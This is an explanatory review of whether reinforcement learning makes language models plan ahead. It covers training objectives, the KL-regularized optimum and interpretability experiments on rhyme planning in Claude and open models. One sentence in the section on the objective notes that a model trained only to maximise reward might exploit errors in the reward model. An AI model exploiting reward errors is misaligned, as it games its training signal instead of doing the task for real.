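# Does reinforcement learning make language models plan ahead? Experiments on planning and apparent reasoning

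## What next-token prediction and reinforcement learning each train a model to do

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a text is likely to continue. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text, over trillions of examples in the larger projects. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions and follows requests. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The procedure usually rates each response as a whole. This is the basis for the claim that RL, unlike pre-training, teaches a model to act as if it had planned its response before writing it.

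The claim that reinforcement learning (RL) makes language models plan ahead conflates several things, though it sounds plausible. Pre-training may already produce some planning, post-training includes much more than RL, and "planning" can refer to the model's internal computation or to the text it writes.

### Generating text one token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model computes the next token. For every position in the text, each of the model's several dozen layers computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Attention lets the state at each position draw on the states at all earlier positions but not later ones. The model converts the final layer's state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks a token according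 to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 runs, and no run can revise a token from an earlier one.

It is tempting to conclude that such a system cannot plan, since it only ever produces the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why this does not follow. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

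P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution over whole texts exactly, including distributions of texts whose writers planned every sentence. If poets tend to choose a rhyme before writing a line, the correct probabilities for the line's third word already depend on the rhymes available at its end. But this argument only shows that such a predictor exists, and training may not find it.

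### What the pre-training loss measures

Training needs a number to reduce, which researchers call the loss. For pre-training, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it as the negative log-likelihood of the text:

loss = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The loss is the sum over all positions, and none of its terms measures whether the text is true, useful or well constructed.

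While computing this loss, the training program always supplies the true preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. The main example here is a line of verse, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." When the program scores the model's prediction of "rabbit", the input contains "His hunger was like a starving", even if the model would have written something else. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

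Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about planning often confuse these two situations. A familiar objection to next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. With a 1 percent chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86 percent. This objection is about generation, and it allows that the model may have learned to predict well but fails to carry a plan through. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry instead that teacher forcing may prevent a model from learning to look ahead at all. The true earlier tokens reveal much about the later ones, so a model can learn to fit the later ones by a shortcut. In the line above, "like a starving" already narrows the last word to something that can starve. The start of the line is harder to predict because a good guess would depend on where the line is going, and the model gets little help there.

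Next-token prediction could, however, also train a model to prepare for later tokens. Later positions draw on earlier hidden states, so an adjustment that improves the prediction of a late token can change what the model computes much earlier. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* They distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something at an early position because later positions will need it, from "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but a non-negligible amount in larger models. Signs of preparation in a large model are therefore weak evidence that RL caused it, since pre-training alone seems able to produce some.

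### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which developers train the model to predict good responses to requests. Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in pre-training, except that the request's tokens normally do not count towards it. Training still uses teacher forcing, but the text now consists of examples of an assistant answering a user.

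In many recipes, the next step is preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to the same request and a judgment about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this sequence in 2022.

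Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without RL. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In the standard version, the model generates no responses during training, and the ones it trains on often come from other models or from an earlier version of the same model. Like RL, DPO compares whole responses, so if feedback on whole responses were enough to produce planning, DPO might produce it too.

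The newest stage applies RL to tasks with checkable answers. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and awards 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests. This basic version doesn't score intermediate steps, so any working the model writes before its answer affects the reward only by changing that answer.

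| Stage | Source of the responses | What the training compares or scores | RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Existing text | Each next token | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers from people or other models | Each next token of the answer | No |
| DPO | Usually earlier or other models | A preferred response against a rejected one | No |
| RLHF | The model in training | The whole response, through a reward model | Yes |
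| RL on checkable answers | The model in training | The final answer, through a checking program | Yes |

### Why "before and after" comparisons mislead

Many experiments compare a base model, which has had only pre-training, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. This is convenient because developers often publish both. The comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole, which can differ greatly from the effect of RL alone.

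One difficulty is that, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, points out, the stages of post-training differ among model families. Some instruction-tuned models have had no RL. In others, RL is a modest addition. By Lambert's account, the Tülu 3 recipe from the Allen Institute for AI used about a million examples for imitation, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for RL.

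Developers can also alternate between imitation and RL, using the output of one stage to train the next. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RL on checkable answers popular, began post-training by imitating more than 100,000 reasoning samples drawn from an earlier RL-trained model. After a long run of RL, its developers collected the new model's better responses, added general examples and trained it to imitate the combined set of about 800,000 samples. A final round of RL followed, and the finished model mixes the effects of both. Other developers train a smaller model only to imitate an RL-trained one, so it may write like a reasoning model without having had any RL itself.

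The base model may also be a flawed starting point for comparison. Developers now often add a phase of "midtraining" on more specialised text between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) observes that this text is often partly in the format of instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) openly state that they deliberately put instruction data and "thinking traces", examples of written reasoning, into the midtraining of what they release as a base model. A comparison that starts from such a model will understate what the examples of reasoning contributed, because the "before" model has already learned from them.

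Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can lead researchers to attribute to RL a change that happened during supervised fine-tuning. In a study that was not about planning, Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to the difference. For two of the models, the developers had published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage, and in both the change had occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

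Comparing checkpoints from different training stages is the best available way to separate the effects of RL from those of earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RL. They also released "RL-Zero" models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, although their base model was already trained on thinking traces during midtraining. A higher score after RL is not always due to what the reward taught. Ettinger and colleagues note that if the midtraining data contain the test questions, RL with spurious rewards can work as well as RL with correct ones. They therefore removed overlapping material from the RL-Zero data.

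### A line that has to end in a rhyme

Suppose a model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and has to write a second line that rhymes. It might write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model could produce this line by either improvising or planning. If it improvises, it generates the words one by one and selects a rhyme only at the last position. If it plans, it represents "rabbit" before the line begins, and this representation helps select the words that lead there.

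The second possibility has two parts, which *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an earlier hidden state represents a later word and helps cause the model to produce it. In backward planning, that same representation also shapes the words in between. For example, "Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit", but a line ending in "habit" would need different words before the rhyme. A model could conceivably plan forward without planning backward, and it would then produce the planned rhyme at the end of a line that didn't suit it.

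The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it. An improvising model would fail to rhyme more often than a planning model, but it might still write "like a starving" for reasons unrelated to rhyme and then add "rabbit" because it fits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, while it completed this couplet.

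### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. To look for rhyme planning, a researcher could collect the hidden states at the end of many first lines, record the word that ended each second line, and train the probe to predict that word from the state. The researcher would then test the probe on couplets not used in training. If it does better than chance, the hidden state contains information about a word the model has not yet written.

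Being able to predict a coming rhyme from a hidden state does not by itself show that the model planned the rhyme. If the state merely recorded the sound of "grab it", a probe could still guess the rhyme well, even if the model did not use that information until the last word. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found something similar in Gemma 2, a Google model. The paper trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state, then examined which features the map relied on. Features that the model had developed to help at later positions contributed less than features that helped predict the next token. The paper takes this as strong evidence for "breadcrumbs", the explanation that later tokens can be predicted from the state because nearby tokens call for similar information, with no planning involved.

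Laubrock found an even clearer case of models failing to use information they contained. When models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones, probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly from every model's hidden states. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. So a change in a model's behavior after training need not mean that the relevant information is new.

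Steering directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher changes the state while the model is generating and observes how the text changes. Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at one layer and one token position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then writes the second line without further changes to its hidden states. If the line now ends in a "pain" rhyme, the state at that early position influenced a word several tokens later. If the words in the middle also change to suit the new ending, that is evidence of backward planning.

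Nainani and colleagues look for a component of the hidden state that points towards a particular later word, such as "rabbit", and subtract it. They count the result as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one of the tokens in between, and eliminates the later word from the output. This tests for planning more directly than adding a vector, which may put the model into a state it would not have reached unaided. Subtraction can still mislead, because subtracting too much produces nonsense, which also lacks the later word. If the word already appears in the prompt, the component may reflect attention to the prompt rather than a plan. Nainani and colleagues classify both kinds of case as "can't say".

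### Three questions in one claim

With these distinctions, the claim that RL teaches models to act as if they had planned divides into three questions.

The couplet is a test of whether language models plan in their hidden states. The strongest evidence comes from interventions that change both the couplet's ending and the words leading up to it.

Many recent models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Some of it reads like a plan. To find out whether models plan in this text, experiments need to test whether the later text depends on the apparent plan.

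The ideal test of whether RL causes either would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have had RL. Laubrock ran this kind of comparison for supervised fine-tuning, measuring the effect of adding 2,000 labelled judgments to otherwise identical training data. Equally well-controlled comparisons for RL are harder to find, and people disagree about what they would show. One view is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Lambert finds this persuasive for light post-training but doubts that it holds for frontier models, where RL uses a growing share of the computing.

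A base model might plan its rhymes without any RL, while an RL-trained model might write long plans that have little to do with its answers. Experiments need measurable definitions of planning and reasoning, which are less demanding than philosophers' accounts. "Apparent reasoning" here means output that has the form or the success of reasoning, whatever process produced it. The experiments define it in several ways, from a correct final answer to a written sequence of steps, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing another.

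## Why rewarding whole responses can favour tokens that pay off later

When RL scores whole responses, a model earns more reward by choosing early tokens that make a good ending more likely. This is the main theoretical reason to expect RL to produce something like planning. The training objective shows how much each token's probability should change.

### The objective and its optimum

Most theoretical accounts of RL for language models start from an objective with two parts:

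objective = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete response and r is its reward. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. The first term is the average reward of the responses that π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over those responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained only to maximise reward might exploit errors in the reward model. In practice π₀ has often had supervised fine-tuning already, but the same argument applies to a base model, and what follows treats π₀ as one.

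If π could be any distribution over responses, the objective would have a single best solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5, correct responses gain a factor of e², or about 7.4, over incorrect ones. The ratio between the probabilities of any two correct responses stays the same. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, which is one source of the dispute over whether RL can exceed the base model's abilities.

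Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this solution follows from the objective, not from any particular algorithm. It is the same for the common RL algorithms PPO and GRPO as for DPO, which does not use RL, so any look-ahead the optimum implies is not specific to RL.

### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model needs a probability for the next token, not for a whole response. To get one from π*, add up the probabilities of all responses that begin with the text so far plus the candidate token, then divide by the total for all responses that begin with the text so far. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the result, which in words is:

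π*(token | text so far) = π₀(token | text so far) × E₀[exp(r/β) | text so far + token] / E₀[exp(r/β) | text so far]

E₀ is an average over the ways the base model might continue. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so only the numerator affects how they compare. Each token's base probability is multiplied by the base model's expected exp(r/β) over continuations from that token. Through this average, the reward affects the probability of even the first token, even if it arrives only at the end of the response.

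Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. An energy-based model scores whole sequences and turns the scores into probabilities, and π* is one such model. Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model corresponds to exactly one next-token predictor. The predictor's score for a token includes a "soft value", a single number that summarises how good the possible continuations are. On their account, RL is an attempt to compress a model of whole responses into a model that writes one token at a time.

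An exact soft value is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of just ten tokens. No model can do this sum as it writes, so it has to learn an approximation that takes less computation.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model can begin its solution to an algebra problem with either of two steps, A or B. It chooses A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. After A it reaches the correct answer 10 percent of the time, and after B 90 percent, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.5.

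The expected exp(r/β) after A is 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64. After B it is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 1.31 for A and 1.35 for B. At the optimum, the probability of B rises from 20 percent to about 51 percent, and accuracy rises from 26 percent to about 72 percent.

About half of the gain in accuracy comes from the change in the opening. A model that chose B 51 percent of the time but otherwise continued as before would be correct about 51 percent of the time. The rest comes from later tokens, which the same formula adjusts, raising accuracy after A from 10 to 45 percent and accuracy after B from 90 to over 98 percent.

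The penalty keeps the optimum well short of perfect accuracy. A model that was always right would have to drift so far from the base model that the penalty would cancel at least 0.67 of its reward of 1. The optimum earns less reward, 0.72, but pays a penalty of only 0.23. A smaller β makes drifting cheaper:

| β | Responses that open with B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no RL | 20% | 26% |
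| 1 | 35% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 69% | 100% |

As β approaches 0, the optimum's probability of opening with B approaches 69 percent. This matches B's share of the base model's correct responses, since 26 of every 100 responses are correct and 18 of those 26 open with B. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, interpret the optimum as the base model conditioned on success. The optimum still opens with A fairly often because, in the limit, it always completes those responses correctly.

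Imitation could produce the same 69 percent. A developer could sample responses from the base model, discard the wrong ones and train the model to predict the tokens of the rest. A model that fit this data perfectly would open with B 69 percent of the time, even though it was trained only with the next-token loss and teacher forcing. DeepSeek R1's training included a step much like this. In both cases, selecting whole responses by their outcome favours B, and RL is one of several ways to do that.

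Without the penalty, any model that always answered correctly would earn full reward, whether it opened with A or B. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, observe that maximising reward alone tends to concentrate probability on a few sequences. Which sequences these are may depend on what the model happened to sample early in training.

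### How training finds the better opening

RL algorithms estimate the averages in the formula from responses the model has written. In 100 responses from the base model above, about 80 open with A, and 8 of these are correct. About 20 open with B, and 18 of these are correct. A simple algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.26, from each response's reward and uses the difference to adjust the probability of every token in that response. The difference is +0.74 for a correct response and −0.26 for a wrong one. On average, it is −0.16 for responses that open with A and +0.64 for those that open with B.

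The algorithm adjusts the probability of the first token after the response has ended, using the actual result rather than a prediction. The trained model then chooses B more often on similar problems, as if it had foreseen the outcome.

The procedure is also noisy. The score covers the whole response, so a useless phrase that happened to appear in a correct answer gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) notes that a final verdict does not uniquely determine how to divide credit among tokens. The phrase should appear about as often in wrong answers, so its pushes should eventually cancel, but this can take many samples.

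For this and other reasons, real training may not reach the optimum. If the algorithm draws eight responses to each prompt, about one group in six will contain no response that opens with B, and that group provides no evidence that B is better. Cohen and colleagues write that finding one correct response to a hard programming problem can easily take thousands of attempts. Zhang also warns that the optimal values describe an exact fit, not the outcome of training a neural network.

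Some algorithms have a different target from π*. Zhang's main method weights each token by the exponential of its expected reward, whereas π* uses the expected exponential of the reward. In the example, one exact step of Zhang's method from the base model would raise the probability of B to about 55 percent, compared with 51 percent under π*. The difference is small here, and both targets favour B.

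Blondel and colleagues show that the KL divergence between a next-token model and the ideal one is at most twice the maximum response length times the largest error in any token's score. For responses of up to 300 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 6, which would allow the two models to differ greatly. Actual models may be much closer to the ideal than the bound guarantees, but the guarantee is weak for long responses.

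### Looking ahead or following a habit

A model that has learned to prefer B may not be comparing where A and B lead. It could have stored a habit, such as opening with B in problems of a certain kind, and its probabilities would be the same either way. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as a way to do the computation for inference during training instead of repeating it for every input. If training has already found which openings succeed, the model does not need to work that out again when it responds.

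*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) calls a similar step "compiling system 2 into system 1", using psychologists' labels for deliberate and automatic thought. The paper instead presents models that use possible continuations while generating text. It cautions that on some tasks the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from the information in the continuations.

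A model could also follow the formula's optimal probabilities closely without planning ahead in the sense of the rhyming couplet. To prefer B, it needs only a rough estimate of how often things go well after B. It does not need to represent the particular answer that B leads to.

Changing the problem so that B no longer works could help distinguish a habit from a comparison. A model with a simple habit would still open with B, while a model that worked out the consequences would switch to A. But a model with many detailed habits might also switch if the altered problem resembled others from its training, so behavior alone is unlikely to show whether a model compares the two openings.

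### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Another argument for RL is that the model trains on text it wrote itself. Suppose a model tends to start the second line of the couplet with "His hunger made him walk", which leaves no easy way to rhyme with "grab it". Under teacher forcing, the model is corrected at "made", because the real line has "was" in that position, and then continues from the real line. It never finishes its own line, so the loss doesn't reflect the rhyme it would have missed. In RL, the model writes the whole line. If the reward depends on rhyme and the line fails to rhyme, training makes the entire line less likely, including its opening.

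Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model is trained on and the text it generates. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, make the strong version of the argument, that teacher forcing never teaches models to handle errors that compound during generation, whereas RL does so by training on the model's own responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that a model that has made an error may not recognise it and may keep reasoning from it.

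*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) looked for this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The paper compared the model's next-token predictions after text written by a larger "teacher" model with its predictions after its own text. It takes the divergence between them as evidence that errors build up as the model writes. This is suggestive, but predictions ought to differ when the preceding texts differ, even if neither text contains a mistake. The teacher's predictions also diverged between the two kinds of text, increasingly as the text got longer.

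It is unclear how much exposure bias matters in ordinary writing. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), which studies a related problem in speech models, cites earlier research that casts doubt on how large exposure bias is in open-ended generation. Without RL, a model can also learn something about recovering from errors by imitating text that contains errors and corrections.

If a result from Jelassi and colleagues holds widely, some of RL's benefit comes from practice on the model's own output rather than from the reward. They trained models on text the models had generated, without rewarding correct answers. Their method instead pushes certain statistics of that text to match those of reference text. In their experiments, models trained this way were as accurate as RL-trained models on problems with checkable answers.

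A model exposed to its own mistakes during RL might learn to recover from them, for example by noticing a wrong step and going back. It might also learn to avoid openings that lead to mistakes later. Either ability could raise its score after RL, but only the second resembles planning ahead.

### Preparation during pre-training

One objection to the exposure argument is that pre-training can also reward preparation for later tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters using a gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. Part of the gradient from the loss on "rabbit" reaches the computation at "grab it", so training can change that earlier computation to help predict "rabbit".

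*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, by Wu, Morris and Levine, tested how much this matters by using myopic training. The model can still read earlier hidden states, but the loss at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still benefit from breadcrumbs, but myopic training does not reward pre-caching, so the difference in loss between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps.

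Wu and colleagues first built a task that demands preparation. At each position, a small model receives a random number and a switch. When the switch is off, the model must output the number. When it is on, the model must output the sum of a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, but computing it straight away makes later sums much easier. The ordinary models computed it, and a probe could read it from the hidden state after the first layer. The models computed it even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so about nine in ten of the stored values would never be needed. On that version, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

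Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so most of the information that helped with later tokens was already useful for predicting the present one. Wu and colleagues also trained a second model that read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but had to predict only the present token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones.

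The gap was larger when the comparison was repeated with Pythia, a family of models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from ordinarily pre-trained models, because training the larger ones from scratch needed more data. They therefore measure how much further myopic training worsens the predictions of a model that may already have learned to prepare for later tokens, not what a model would learn if its training were myopic from the start. The largest model is also small by current standards. The direction of the result still matters because the training involved no RL.

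A newer paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in very small models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Model size is evidently not the only influence, although these results can't be compared directly with those for GPT-2 because the data and models differ. Probes for grammatical features, such as parts of speech, worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was.

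The paper also identifies circuit sharing, another way for a model to acquire information that the next token does not require. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because one position needs it can also appear at other positions. In a model trained on the board game Othello, both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped the model represent squares that had no effect on the legal next moves. Circuit sharing is therefore another reason why a probe may find information early even if it is not there for later use.

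How far ahead a next-token model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal computation shared with the tokens it later produced. In text from an artificial grammar, the shared information mostly concerned the next few tokens. On a path-finding task it extended much further, even for a model trained only on next-token prediction. However, teacher forcing leads to failure on some other path-finding problems. Blondel and colleagues argue that such failures come from the difficulty of minimising the loss rather than from the loss itself, whose ideal solution includes look-ahead. They tested the underlying theory on tiny models with few enough possible sequences to enumerate, and found that a next-token predictor and a model that scored whole sequences reached the same minimum loss.

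Pre-training and RL still reward different things. If 80 percent of the solutions in the pre-training text open with A, the best next-token predictor opens with A 80 percent of the time, however often those solutions fail. It may prepare well for what usually follows A, but the pre-training loss does not favour B for leading to correct answers more often, whereas RL on correct answers does. Rhyming verse differs from the algebra example because most couplets in existing text rhyme, so a base model can reduce its loss by preparing a rhyme early.

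## Rhyming couplets: choosing the last word before writing the line

If pre-training rewards preparing a rhyme early, even models trained without RL should show some preparation when they write couplets. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by changing hidden states around the end of the first line and observing the effect on the second.

### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues began with the "grab it" couplet, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the "starving rabbit" line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it did not plan.

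The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that redescribes the model's internal computation in terms of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features had contributed to "rabbit" and found an important group at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

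The transcoder only approximates the model, so the researchers checked the result by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended its line with "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at each token of the prompt in turn, which affected the ending only when they did it at the line break.

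Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the earlier words in the line. These features promoted others that are active before comparisons, such as "like a". Without them, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." The couplet therefore meets the criteria for both forward and backward planning.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. After a line about moonlight, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Other lines fit the injected word less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

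The 70 percent figure measures how often the model writes towards a word that researchers inserted, not how often it picks a word early by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed these features in the other poems or the model had not planned. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents those successes. They also studied only the finished model, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the planning.

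### Steering 23 open models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a simpler test that other researchers could repeat. They used 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including both base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, whose base version is not public. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they had Claude write 105 first lines. They used 85 to calculate steering vectors and 20 for testing, and sampled 50 second lines for each test line.

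The simplest metric is the rhyme rate, the share of second lines that end in the right rhyme family. Under steering, the right family is the one the vector points towards. If steering after a line ending in "wing" makes the model end the next line with an "-ight" word about as often as it would normally rhyme, the hidden state at that position controls the rhyme. Steered rates were close to normal rhyme rates in most models and fell well short only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed least without steering.

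Maar and colleagues used regeneration to test for backward planning. Suppose a model follows a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick." The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains the word to rhyme with, so if the model still chooses an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words must lead towards that rhyme. The researchers estimate chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appear in the same position. Every model scored above chance. When steering had changed a line's rhyme, regeneration recovered the new rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

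A third group of metrics compares the model's predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. These metrics measure how often steering changes the most probable next token, how often it changes the whole next-token distribution by a KL divergence above 1, and how early in the line either change first occurs. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the unsteered line immediately after "above", several words before the rhyme.

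In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering there might do little more than make the model treat "wing" as if it were "light". The model could then look back at the altered word and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Steering at the line break, which is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues did, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

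In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. The heads attended to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but made a significant difference only at certain positions, usually towards the end. At least in these examples, the model seems to have used the rhyme information mostly for the last few words.

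Steering towards a particular word was harder than steering towards a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" or "light", the probability of a given word changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The "plan" in these open models may often be little more than a sound. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude.

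### A rhyme can be present at the line break without being used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break in models of up to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better. The hidden states there therefore contain information about the rhyme that hidden states in ordinary text do not contain about words that far ahead. In the largest model of each family, the line break was also clearly more informative than the first token of the second line.

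Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model processed the "fright" prompt, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" prompt, a technique called activation patching. If the line then ended in a word like "appear", the replaced state had influenced the rhyme. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states at every layer:

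| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing every layer's state at the last word is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the middle column mostly measures how well the model rhymes. The last column is more informative about planning. Only Gemma 3 27B relied heavily on the line break. Replacing one layer at a time showed that its rhyme depended on the last word in the early layers and on the line break from around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Llama 3 70B is more than twice as large and showed no such shift, so size alone does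 not produce it. Each percentage comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but there is little doubt about the gap between 67 percent and the rest.

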